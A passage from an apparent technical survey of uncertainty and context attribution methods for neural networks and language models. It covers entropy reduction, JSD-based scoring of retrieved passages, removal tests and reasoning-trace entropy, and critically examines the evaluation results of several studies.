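Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, avoid differentiating the variance. They explain each network's prediction separately and then compute how the explanations vary together. Let R_im be the contribution of input i to the prediction of network m. If the contributions add up to the prediction, then

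Var_m(y_m) = Σ_i Σ_j Cov_m(R_im, R_jm),

because the variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances. The terms with i = j form the diagonal of the covariance matrix and belong to single inputs, while the others belong to pairs.

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 in one network, and 1 and 1 in another. Both networks predict 2, so the predictive variance is zero. But each input's contribution has a variance of 1, and the two contributions have a covariance of −1. The entries of the covariance matrix therefore sum to zero, which matches the predictive variance. The diagonal entries show that each input's contribution differs between the networks, but these differences cancel in the prediction. An analyst who looked only at the diagonal would wrongly conclude that both inputs made the ensemble uncertain.

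Bley and colleagues nevertheless found that the diagonal alone did better in their removal test than scores that included the pairs. They ran the test on the 100 most uncertain test cases in each of seven regression datasets. They replaced the inputs one at a time, highest score first, with values sampled to fit the remaining inputs, and tracked the variance. The table gives the average area under the variance curve, where lower is better.

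| Method | Ten separately trained networks | One network with random dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of relevance-propagation scores, diagonal only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Relevance propagation applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Shapley sampling applied to the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients applied to the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Input times gradient applied to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
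| Plain gradient of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The plain gradient did by far the worst, as expected from its blind spot. Among the other methods, the type of attribution mattered less than one might expect. Shapley sampling, a perturbation method, did better than two gradient methods on the separately trained networks and slightly worse than them on the network with dropout.

In the retraining experiment mentioned earlier, the correct attribution was partly known. Bley and colleagues trained five image classifiers to distinguish men from women using photographs without eyeglasses, then showed them faces with eyeglasses. The attributions concentrated on the eyeglasses, and attribution to the eyeglasses fell sharply after the researchers continued training on the omitted photographs. The result was similar for hats. The test used the 100 images whose uncertainty fell most after the extra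 training, so it shows that the method can find a missing feature in favourable cases.

### Five attribution methods on wine and digits

Schiller and colleagues used the diagonal of this covariance matrix to compare explainers on several criteria. They used two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of wines described by 11 measurements, where the task was to predict quality. They trained small networks on five different splits of each dataset and explained 100 test cases per split.

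They obtained varied predictions from one network, rather than training many, by switching off randomly chosen neurons (Monte Carlo dropout) or connections (dropconnect) each time it ran. On the wine data, they explained these predictions with relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, sampled Shapley values (SHAP) and LIME. The table gives the wine results with dropout.

| Method | Removal test (lower is better) | Repeatability, cosine | Repeatability, rank correlation | Spread of scores over inputs (nats) | Rank change of a shifted input |
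|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 1.115 | 0.976 | 0.961 | 1.722 | 0.715 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.119 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 1.704 | 0.719 |
| Input times gradient | 1.124 | 0.979 | 0.966 | 1.695 | 0.719 |
| SHAP | 1.219 | 0.964 | 0.005 | 2.378 | −0.498 |
| LIME | 1.209 | 0.947 | 0.128 | 2.356 | −2.012 |

The methods scored nearly the same on the removal test, which worked much like that of Bley and colleagues. If the areas are relative to the starting uncertainty, as the paper's discussion implies, values above 1 mean that removing the supposed sources of uncertainty made the network more uncertain on average. With dropconnect instead of dropout, the values fell to between 0.89 and 0.95. The choice between dropout and dropconnect therefore affected the result more than the choice of explainer did.

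To test repeatability, the researchers explained the same case several times with different random seeds. SHAP's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.964 across runs but a rank correlation of almost zero, because it gave nearly the same score to every input. The spread of its scores was 2.378 nats, close to the maximum of ln 11, or 2.398 nats, for 11 inputs. The scores were therefore similar overall from run to run, but small random differences decided the order of the inputs.

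The last column comes from a test with an expected answer. Schiller and colleagues moved one input at a time to four standard deviations above its mean and checked whether its uncertainty rank improved. They computed

(old rank − new rank) / old rank,

where rank 1 means the largest score. The formula is lopsided. An input that climbs from tenth to first gains 0.9, while one that falls from first to tenth loses 9.

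With 11 inputs, each shifted in turn, random ranks would average about −0.65, so the chance level is therefore not zero. A method that always ranked the shifted input first would average 0.73, and one that always ranked it last would average −2.02. On this scale, the gradient methods and relevance propagation were almost perfect, SHAP was little better than chance, and LIME ranked the shifted input last nearly every time. Noise alone could not produce LIME's result, so something in the set-up must have systematically lowered the shifted input's rank.

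The near-perfect scores are also partly a result of the formula used to compute them. Bley and colleagues show that if the networks are linear, an input's diagonal score is its squared value times the variance of its weight across the ensemble. For standardised inputs, moving a value from one standard deviation above the mean to four multiplies the score by 16, even though disagreement about the weight has not increased. This is correct for a linear ensemble, because the predictive variance grows the same way, but in a nonlinear network the score may rise even if the variance does not.

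On the digits, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 patches in each image. The average rank change was negative for every method, from −0.14 to −0.44, and they suggest that the test may not suit images well. Random ranks would average even lower, about −2.6, if the inverted pixels started at ranks spread evenly over all 784. The inversion itself may also have lowered these averages, because it turns the white strokes of a digit black. If black has the value zero, input times gradient must then give those pixels a score of zero, whatever the network does with them.

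The poor results for SHAP and LIME are weak evidence against perturbation methods in general. Schiller and colleagues explain that the covariance construction requires an explainer whose scores are linear in the prediction and add up to it. Explainers that rely on random sampling do not meet this condition. Their scores vary between runs even if the network does not, so the covariance diagonal adds their sampling error to the network's disagreement. If the sampling error is larger, the resulting scores mostly measure the explainer's noise, which would account for SHAP's almost equal scores. The researchers included both methods to check that their tests would penalise them.

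Bley and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying the perturbation method directly to the variance. In their tests, Shapley sampling was competitive with Integrated Gradients. Shapley values of a variance output also did best on the tabular data with planted noise.

Schiller and colleagues are cautious about single tests. In a test of whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, SHAP did best on the wine data, perhaps because scores that hardly depend on the input change little between similar inputs. In the removal test, the explainers largely agreed about which wines were easy and which were hard, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, but the correlation was only 0.04 on the digits.

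### Confidence on incomplete inputs

Removal tests and entropy reductions both depend on a network responding sensibly when part of its input is missing. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) was an early and influential warning that it may not. Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the word with the lowest gradient score from a sentence and stopped just before the network's prediction changed. If the scores were meaningful to people, the remaining words should have been the important ones.

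In one example, a network read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78 percent confidence. After the procedure reduced the question to the single word "did", the network gave the same correct answer with 91 percent confidence.

The experiments covered three kinds of task: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, to an average of 1.5 to 2.3 words, and left the paragraph, image or first sentence intact. The models' confidence fell slightly on two tasks and rose on the third. People did much worse with the shortened texts, with their score on the paragraph questions dropping from 81 to 32 and their accuracy on the image questions from 76 to 41 percent. When asked to choose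 between these texts and randomly shortened ones, they split almost evenly.

In another example, the first word removed was "Broncos", from a question about where the Broncos football team had practised. Without it, a person cannot tell which team the question concerns, but the network's confidence hardly changed, so an entropy score would rate the word as unimportant. Feng and colleagues argue that the fault lies with the network rather than the score, because the network was not using the word. That defence holds for reliance in the full sentence, but not for later steps, where the scores became erratic. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted.

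As a remedy, they trained the networks further with the objective

Σ log p(y|x) + λ Σ H(p(y|x̃)),

where x is a normal text with correct answer y and x̃ is a shortened one. The second term rewards high entropy on the fragments. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed, and the average length of a shortened paragraph question rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The Tesla question now stopped at "spend Astor money on ?", with 52 percent confidence. People's score on the shortened paragraph questions rose from 32 to 52. Training on randomly shortened texts had no such benefit. The networks' behaviour on fragments is thus partly a product of training, so two equally accurate networks can assign very different entropy reductions to the same word.

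These networks were small by current standards, but large language models also tolerate heavy deletion. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples while requiring the content of the output to stay the same. It removed 65 percent of the characters on average, and the figure reached 87 percent for a model with 70 billion parameters. Worked examples repeat one another, so the remaining text may still make sense, unlike the single word "did". The result is therefore better evidence that the prompts were redundant than that the models' confidence was misplaced.

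van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, measured the effect of missing information on confidence directly. He asked gpt-4o-mini 400 questions about short passages, cut each passage to various lengths, and sampled ten answers at each length. Entropy over the sampled answers rose steadily as the passage shrank, and the full passage removed about 80 percent of the uncertainty present without it. Confidence, measured as the share of the most common answer, fell much more slowly. In a subset of 148 questions that depended strongly on the passage, accuracy without it was 5 percent, while the average confidence was still 52 percent.

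This favours entropy over confidence as a warning that information is missing, though van Buuren had partly selected the subset for high entropy without the passage. Individual questions support it less well. For 54 of the 400 questions, the model gave the same correct answer with and without the passage, with almost no entropy either way. For another 41, it consistently gave a wrong answer without the passage and the right one with it. For example, it said AFC stood for "Asian Football Confederation" until the passage showed that the topic was American football.

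The entropy reduction is close to zero in both groups. An analyst who took zero to mean that the passage had no effect would be wrong about 41 of these 95 questions. Those 41 are naturally occurring cases of the flipped answer, which a divergence would detect.

### Grading an entropy score by entropy

Perez, Wang and Bley and their colleagues all graded uncertainty attributions mainly by how far uncertainty fell after they removed high-scoring inputs. This test is circular, because a program that tried every possible set of pixels and chose the one whose removal lowered entropy most would get a perfect grade even if the network's prediction depended on entirely different pixels. The test can show whether a faster method approximates that exhaustive search, but not whether a change in entropy was the right thing to look for. An input whose removal switched the network from one confident answer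 to another would get no credit.

Overconfidence makes the problem worse. If a network is wrongly certain about damaged images, damaging an image lowers entropy, and the method that damages it most effectively scores best. Both Perez and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also record the largest reduction reached so far at each step, so pixels whose removal raises uncertainty do not lower the score.

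The two groups blurred pixels to remove them but chose the strength of the blur in opposite ways. Perez and colleagues used the weakest blur that maximized the network's uncertainty on fully blurred images. Wang and colleagues chose the blur for each image that minimized the network's uncertainty. Blur IG did badly in the first test, removing 10 percent of the entropy on digits and 8 percent on clothing at the early point. In the second, it beat every other method on two of the four datasets. The datasets and networks also differed, so the choice of blur may not fully explain the difference in results, but readers cannot treat the two sets of scores as measurements of the same thing.

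Wang and colleagues also ran a test that does not use entropy to score the attributions. They replaced a 10-by-10-pixel patch in each image with the same region of another image, kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most, and checked whether the attributions located the patch. A randomly placed box would locate it less than 5 percent of the time. The table compares the two tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

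| Method | Uncertainty removed by blurring up to 5% of pixels | Patches found |
|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | 97.1% | 12.5% |
| UA-Backprop | 84.8% | 28.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 80.0% | 26.0% |
| Plain gradient | 79.8% | 9.0% |
| FullGrad (gradients of the inputs and internal biases) | 77.2% | 28.5% |
| CLUE | 62.8% | 21.0% |
| δ-CLUE (a variant of CLUE) | 57.7% | 24.0% |

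The two rankings are almost unrelated. Blur IG removed nearly all the uncertainty but found only one patch in eight, while the two methods that did worst in the blurring test found about twice as many. The patch test is biased too, since its target is a compact square and it penalises methods that highlight scattered pixels. Even the best methods missed more than 70 percent of the patches.

Wang and colleagues also used the attributions to weight image regions while retraining a classifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 31.6 percent without weighting, 32.2 percent with Blur IG and 36.5 percent with UA-Backprop. Blur IG, which had won the blurring test, again did poorly. For an uncertainty score M, the weight was M(1 − M), which grows with M up to one half, so below that point retraining put more emphasis on regions to which the method had attributed more of the uncertainty. If this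 emphasis caused the gain in accuracy, some of the regions that made the classifier uncertain also helped it recognise the object.

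## Experiments on context passages in language models

Many systems search a collection of texts and put the retrieved passages into a language model's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Context attribution is the task of finding which of those passages a response depends on. Several question-answering datasets mark the sentences that contain the answer, so researchers can check an uncertainty-based score against labels that aren't computed from entropy, rather than against another measure of uncertainty.

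### Three scores for a removed sentence

Most methods keep the model's response fixed, delete part of the context, and rerun the model to see how its predictions for the response's tokens change. They differ in how they measure the change. Suppose the response is the single token "Oslo", the model considers four cities, and an analyst deletes three sentences one at a time. The scores are in bits.

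| Context | Oslo / Bergen / Turku / Malmö (%) | Entropy reduction | Fall in log-probability of "Oslo" | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50 / 40 / 5 / 5 | – | – | – |
| Without sentence A | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Without sentence B | 2 / 88 / 5 / 5 | −0.75 | 4.64 | 0.27 |
| Without sentence C | 10 / 5 / 80 / 5 | −0.44 | 2.32 | 0.50 |

Each score ranks a different sentence first. Entropy reduction is highest for A, because without it the model's answer is little better than a guess. The drop in log-probability is largest for B, because deleting it makes "Oslo" 25 times less likely. JSD is highest for C, because deleting it shifts the most probability between cities. Deleting either B or C changes the model's leading answer, but both have negative entropy reductions, so an analyst looking for drops in uncertainty would rank them below a sentence with no effect.

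JSD adds at most 1 bit per token to the total for a long response, but the fall in log-probability has no limit, so a single token that becomes nearly impossible can dominate the log-probability total.

Gradient methods involve the same choice of target. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) presents one such method with three possible targets: the score of a chosen token, the whole predictive distribution, and the model's confidence.

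### Finding the answer sentence with JSD

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use JSD in a method they call ARC-JSD. For a question Q, a context C and a response with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the score of sentence cᵢ is

JSD(cᵢ) = Σⱼ JSD( P(rⱼ | C, Q) ‖ P(rⱼ | C without cᵢ, Q) ).

Each prediction also conditions on the earlier response tokens. The method selects the highest-scoring sentence as the source of the response.

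Li and colleagues tested it on 440 questions from TyDi QA, whose contexts average about 5 sentences, and on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose contexts average 51 and 94 sentences. Questions in the last two datasets require facts from more than one place. The researchers used Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion.

The baselines included two well-known methods. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), deletes many random sets of sentences, records the response's probability each time, and fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. MIRAGE, by Qi and colleagues, finds the response tokens whose predictions shift when the context is removed, then uses gradients to trace them to context tokens.

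ARC-JSD picked the labelled sentence more often than the baselines did. Li and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of about 10.7 percent alongside their MuSiQue results. JSD also did better than KL divergence and three other distance measures. The study did not test entropy reduction, so its result supports looking for shifts in the distribution, but not for drops in uncertainty.

The method needs one run per sentence plus one for the complete context, or about 95 runs for a typical MuSiQue question. ContextCite used a fixed number, either 32 or 256. On MuSiQue, ARC-JSD is therefore nearly three times as cheap as the larger version and about three times as expensive as the smaller one. (The paper's cost formula squares ContextCite's number of runs, which exaggerates both differences, since no run reads more than the whole context.)

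The sum can also be broken down by token. When a model answered "A mosquito has two wings", deleting the sentence that mentions "a pair of wings" affected the prediction of "two" more than that of any other token. The breakdown helps separate the factual part of a response from wording the model would have produced anyway.

The size of a score is harder to interpret. In one example, Gemma 2 answered "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" and the top sentence scored 41.86. The formula adds at most 1 bit per token, so that score would require at least 42 tokens, far more than this answer has. The published scores must therefore use some other scale. Longer responses also tend to get higher scores. Scores for sentences in the same context are comparable, but a fixed threshold for all questions would be unreliable.

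### Supporting evidence and causes of a response

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) treats an attribution as a pairing of part of a response with a source, accepted if an evaluator scores the pair above a cutoff. The choice of evaluator determines whether the attribution is corroborative, meaning the source supports the response, or contributive, meaning the source caused the model to produce it.

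ARC-JSD is meant to identify what caused a model's answer, but the labels used to grade it mark supporting evidence. Annotators chose sentences that justify the correct answer, without reference to any particular model's input or training. If a model could already answer correctly without the context, the labelled sentence may have had no influence. If a misleading passage caused a wrong answer, a method that correctly identified that passage would be marked wrong.

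Li and colleagues also had a language model check the responses for which ARC-JSD had found the labelled sentence, and about 99 percent were correct. Agreement with the labels therefore comes almost entirely from questions the model answered correctly. This makes it weak evidence about how well the method explains errors, though people often want attributions for that purpose.

When an answer depends on several facts, deletion can miss one of them. One of their examples asks for the birth date of the person who was part of Ratata, a Swedish pop group. The sentence with Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64, but the sentence naming him as the group's singer scored only 0.11. In another example, which asks where the company that owns the Tom Thumb grocery stores is based, the two relevant passages scored similarly. The passage placing Albertsons in Boise scored 6.73, and the one linking Tom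 Thumb to Albertsons scored 6.14.

Two differences probably explain the gap. First, a second sentence in the Ratata context links Scocco to the group, so deleting one leaves the other. Second, the Ratata response names Scocco before it gives the date. Because the method holds the response fixed, the model still has his name in its input when it predicts the date, even if the linking sentence is gone. The Boise response gives the city before it mentions Albertsons, so the model still depends on the linking sentence when it predicts the city.

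### Entropy reduction inside attention heads

*Fact or Hallucination?* is the closest of these projects to information-gain attribution. Its method, Shapley NEAR, uses the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It converts each head's output at the last token of the question into a distribution over the vocabulary and measures that distribution's entropy with and without the context. It adds up the reductions over all heads and layers, then divides the total among the context sentences using Shapley values. The NEAR score is the average of those values, and a low score is meant to indicate that the answer may be a hallucination, a confident statement that is false or unsupported.

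The experiments tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. NEAR's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for INSIDE, the strongest alternative. INSIDE also uses the model's internal states.

This result is good evidence that total entropy reduction carries a warning signal, but it does not test the attribution to sentences. For a context x of n sentences,

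NEAR = (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ = IG(x)/n,

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of sentence i and IG(x) is the total reduction from the whole context. Any other division of the same total would give the same NEAR score. The paper reports that Shapley values raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.85, but the comparison was with scores for each sentence on its own, which need not add up to the total. Dividing by n also means that padding a context with sentences that have no effect lowers the score.

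The entropies also describe the outputs of individual heads rather than the model's answer. Later layers combine each head's output with many others, so entropy could fall slightly in a thousand heads, each favoring different tokens, without falling in the final prediction.

The paper's most useful finding for attribution is that some sentences without the answer lowered entropy and made the model falsely confident, when their scores should have been near zero. Adding random text hardly changed the scores of sentences without the answer, but adding misleading text that partly matched the rest of the context raised them sharply. A drop in entropy can therefore come from a passage that merely resembles an answer.

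Other sentences without the answer raised entropy, which the researchers interpret as the model's training overriding the context. That interpretation is doubtful, because a sentence that rightly made the model less confident in a wrong answer would also raise entropy. The researchers had more success using negative scores as a practical signal. Switching off six heads with strongly negative scores raised the AUC on one dataset from 0.85 to 0.89.

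### Combining divergence with curvature

Another method has an information term that is sometimes described as a change in uncertainty but is really a divergence. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score the influence of token i on the next token as

Aᵢ = Mᵢ (β Sᵢ + γ D(P‖P₋ᵢ)).

Here P is the model's prediction and P₋ᵢ is its prediction with token i masked. Mᵢ measures how much attention flows from token i to the prediction. Sᵢ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes, which can reveal an effect where the gradient is close to zero. The user sets the weights β and γ. The KL term would detect a flipped answer that entropy does not.

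To test HETA, the researchers joined part of a story to a science passage and asked a question that only the science passage answers. They built 2,000 such texts and had two language models mark the relevant words. Their measure is the share of credit on the marked words minus the share on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, compared with −0.18 to −0.09 for ContextCite and −0.41 to −0.28 for Integrated Gradients. However, the credit HETA assigns is never negative and the researchers rescaled it to sum to one, so the measure as defined cannot exceed 1, and at most the order of the methods is informative.

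*Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, a poster by Pramanik, Velasquez and colleagues that calls the same method HEAT, reports how well each part does alone. The KL term alone scored 2.23, 1.21 and 2.74 on three measures, while the full method scored 9.78, 2.31 and 4.70. If those figures are right, masking a token and measuring the shift captures only part of what the full method finds. The full method took 455 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 2 to 10 seconds for the baselines.

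### Averaging over the words a prompt could have contained

Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical prompt, and a mask may be unlike anything in the training data. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead treat one prompt token as unknown and average over everything it could have been. Their score is

A = log [ P(r | p) / Σ P(r | p′) B(p′) ],

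where r is the response, p is the actual prompt, and p′ is the prompt with another token in that position. The weight B(p′) is the probability of that token given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so they use Bayes' rule to take the later words into account. This is conditional sampling with every possible replacement included. It needs no tuning, but it is slow because the model must process a version of the prompt for every token in its vocabulary.

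A contextual entropy is also calculated for each position in the prompt. It measures how uncertain the model would be about the token there if it were hidden, whereas predictive entropy measures uncertainty about the answer. How easily a hidden word can be guessed does not determine whether it matters to the answer.

In tests on eight small models and seven prompts, tokens with scores near zero mostly had low contextual entropy, while tokens with clearly positive or negative scores had higher values. Part of this pattern follows from the formula. The average in the denominator includes the actual prompt, so it is at least P(r | p) B(p), and therefore

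A ≤ −log B(p).

A token's score cannot exceed its surprisal given the rest of the prompt. If a token has a probability of 95 percent given the other words, its score is at most 0.07 bits, no matter how much replacing it would change the response. A low score for a predictable token is therefore poor evidence that the model does not rely on it.

Tokens with high contextual entropy but scores near zero were more common in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Shilpika and colleagues take them as a sign of incomplete training, because a well-trained model should rarely treat an unpredictable word in a sensible prompt as noise. But some unpredictable words are irrelevant. A character's name in a story, for example, may have no bearing on a question about the weather.

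Researchers followed up on the negative scores with a more direct test. They gave a small Llama model a text labelled "Passage", followed by a question about the launch of the Cassini space probe, and its confused response began "1997?". Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, meaning that likely replacements would have made that response more probable. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", which the model's probabilities favoured, the new response began "The answer is 1997." This shows that the model relied on the label, which contained no information about the launch.

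They also compared their score with two gradient methods and three perturbation methods on six of the models. The tests included replacing the highest-ranked tokens and measuring the fall in the response's log-probability. Their method usually beat the others or came close. Seven prompts are too few to settle the ranking. A score based on the response's log-probability also has an advantage in tests that measure the same thing.

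### Repeated facts and the cost of removal

Retrieved passages often repeat one another, so deleting them one at a time can give every source of a fact a score near zero. Li and colleagues suggest that when every sentence has a tiny score, the model answered from memory or the passages were irrelevant, but repetition is a third explanation. Deleting the whole context distinguishes repetition from the other two. If deleting any one passage leaves the response unchanged but deleting all of them changes it, the passages mattered and at least two of them could substitute for each other.

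In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) present RISE, an attribution method meant to avoid rewarding repetition. It scores each passage by its mutual information with the output given all the other passages, then rescales the scores to sum to one. In their example, someone asks three people for directions to a café. The first two say to turn left, the third says to turn right, and the person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues argue that the credit should go to whoever said "left" first, and almost none to the person who repeated it.

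Their formula does not do this. They prove that two exact copies both score zero, because each is recoverable from the other. Adding a copy of a useful passage therefore reduces the original's score to zero, so their claim that adding a redundant passage leaves the original passages' scores unchanged cannot be true in general. RISE prevents repetition from inflating a fact's importance, but it can also remove a repeated fact from the explanation.

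The experiments give little reason to prefer RISE to simple deletion. In 30 tests on GPT-2 with overlapping passages, the two methods had identical results on both measures. In another test of 20 examples with duplicated or reworded passages, RISE split credit between copies less than deletion did but more than attention weights. Its rankings were the least stable of the three.

In one example, deletion assigned 92 percent of the credit to the question and 8 percent to one passage, because without the question the model had nothing to answer. A simplified version of RISE assigned almost no credit to the question and spread it over the passages and the system instructions. Neither result is a good list of sources. To compare passages, an analyst can keep the question in place and score only the passages.

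Deleting units one at a time takes too much computation when the units are small. For example, deleting each token of a 100,000-token prompt separately takes 100,000 runs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effects of all these deletions together. They give each token a weight that can gradually remove it from the model's attention, then measure how the response's log-probability and its gradient change when many weights move at once in random directions. They use these measurements to estimate the effect of fully removing each token. For the few tokens whose estimates have the largest expected errors, they run the deletions and measure the effects directly.

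For an error of about ε, the method needs a number of runs proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, regardless of prompt length. Ignoring the constant factor, an error of 0.01 takes a little over 200 runs, although each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that the higher-order effects of fading tokens shrink quickly.

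Their only test used 12 short texts and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One text reported that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and the question asked for the colour. They identified that text from its gradient, measured its effect exactly, and estimated the effects of the other 11. The estimated higher-order effects shrank as stability requires, at least up to the fourth order. They note that with so few texts, deleting each one may be faster.

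The method estimates the effect of deleting one text at a time, so, like the deletions themselves, it misses a model's reliance on facts that appear in several texts. However, it can also treat a group of texts as one unit.

### Stating what an attribution explains

Many of these disagreements arise because the methods answer different questions. Nguyen proposes that every study state an "attribution contract" with five parts:

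- the score that the attribution explains, such as a log-probability;
- what the analyst holds fixed;
- the output in question, such as one token or a whole response;
- the process that generates the output;
- the parts of the input that can receive credit.

The table applies the idea to the methods above.

| Method | Score | What changes | Output explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of the response | Random sets of sentences | Whole response |
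| ARC-JSD | JSD, summed over tokens | One sentence | Whole response |
| MIRAGE | Gradient | Context tokens | Tokens sensitive to the context |
| Shapley NEAR | Entropy reduction | Sets of sentences | Readings from attention heads |
| HETA | KL divergence and curvature, weighted by attention | One token | Next token |
| Probabilistic attribution | Log-probability of the response | One token, averaged over replacements | Whole response |

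Only Shapley NEAR measures a drop in entropy, and it does so inside the model. The success of the other methods therefore supports the broader claim that changing an input and watching the predictions helps locate what a response depends on.

Nguyen tested how much the choice of target affects attributions by applying Integrated Gradients to the same tokens with three targets: a token's raw score before softmax, its probability, and the logarithm of that probability. The rank correlations between the resulting attributions were only 0.47 to 0.62. The lowest was between the probability and its logarithm, even though each determines the other, because taking the logarithm changes the weight given to each part of the path from the baseline. Deletion avoids this problem, since the sentence whose removal lowers a probability most also lowers its logarithm most. But ranking deletions by their effect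 on entropy can still give a different order, as the city example shows.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the path of Integrated Gradients. With 50 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should explain was 121 percent of that change. Keeping the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap to 37 percent. Even though the scores did not add up correctly, they ranked tokens better than random orders did for 91 percent of targets in a deletion test.

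The contract would make studies easier to compare, but its five parts omit the removal method, which a complete description of an entropy score also needs. Two studies could match on all five parts and still get different results because one deletes a word and the other averages over replacements.

### Changing an answer and raising confidence

A passage can change a model's answer or make the model more certain of an answer it would have given anyway. None of the three scores reliably distinguishes these effects. For example, a passage about one question might raise the probability of the model's existing answer from 60 to 98 percent, while a passage about another question raises an answer from 40 to 60 percent, moving it ahead of the only alternative.

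| Effect of the passage | Before | After | Entropy reduction | Gain in log-probability | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in the same answer | 60/40 | 98/2 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Changes the leading answer | 40/60 | 60/40 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

All three scores are larger for the passage that leaves the answer unchanged. Raising a threshold would therefore first remove the passage that changed the answer.

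The direct test is to delete the passage and let the model answer again. The usual procedure is instead to hold the original response fixed and recalculate its probability, and Nguyen treats the two as separate contracts. Because a new response may express the same answer in different words, the analyst has to compare meanings. If the model samples its responses at random, the analyst also needs to compare how often each answer appears across several responses with and without the passage. This comparison separates questions where the passage corrected a consistently wrong answer from questions where the model was right either way, which entropy reduction did not distinguish in van Buuren's experiment.

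A passage that raises the model's confidence can still matter in practice, since a doctor might act on a diagnosis at 98 percent confidence but order another test at 60 percent. In that case, a drop in entropy is worth reporting, provided the report also gives the answer the model preferred without the passage. Rescoring a fixed response is least reliable when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because that reasoning may already contain the fact the analyst deleted from the context.

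## Experiments on reasoning steps in language models

Many language models now write a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Attribution methods can credit a sentence in the trace for the answer, just as they can credit a retrieved passage. Researchers use two different entropies to assign that credit and often conflate them.

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token prediction at one position in the trace, and it measures how unsure the model was about what to write there. Answer entropy is the entropy of the final answer. A step's entropy reduction is the answer entropy before the step minus the answer entropy after it. Only this drop in answer entropy is an entropy reduction in the sense used so far.

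### How token entropy limits a step's effect

Answer entropy partway through a trace can mean two things, depending on whether an analyst lets the model finish the trace many times and counts the answers, or interrupts it and forces an answer at once. Suppose a problem needs one calculation, and a model forced to answer before doing it would guess evenly among eight numbers. The table gives three tokens the model might write, with average values in bits.

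| What the token does | Token entropy | Drop in entropy of forced answers | Drop in entropy of answers from finished traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two equally likely methods with the same result | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one of two equally likely methods with different results | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| States the result of a calculation that the model always does the same way | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last column obeys a rule that the middle one does not. If the model finishes its traces, the distribution of answers before a token is the average of the distributions after each possible token, so the concavity guarantee applies. The average drop is then the mutual information between the token T and the answer A, and

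I(T; A) ≤ H(T).

A token that the model was certain to write therefore cannot reduce the entropy of answers from finished traces. High token entropy is necessary for a large average effect of this kind, but the first row shows it is not sufficient. Forced answers do not meet the averaging condition, so a token with no entropy can remove 3 bits, as in the third row.

For a whole sentence, the limit is roughly the sum of its token entropies, not their mean. A 40-token sentence averaging 0.1 bits per token can therefore show a larger effect than a three-token sentence averaging 1 bit per token, although ranking by mean entropy would put the shorter sentence first.

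### Forking tokens

The best-known case for token entropy as a signal comes from a reinforcement learning paper, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which often open a new line of reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

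They tested the idea by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forking tokens gave far better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense.

Part of this result follows from how temperature rescales probabilities. If a token has a probability of 99 percent and its only rival has 1 percent, halving the temperature lowers the rival's share to 0.01 percent, so the text hardly changes. Doubling the temperature raises that share to 9 percent, which introduces many wrong digits in a long calculation. Changing low-entropy tokens turned the output into nonsense, which is evidence that the answer depends heavily on them too.

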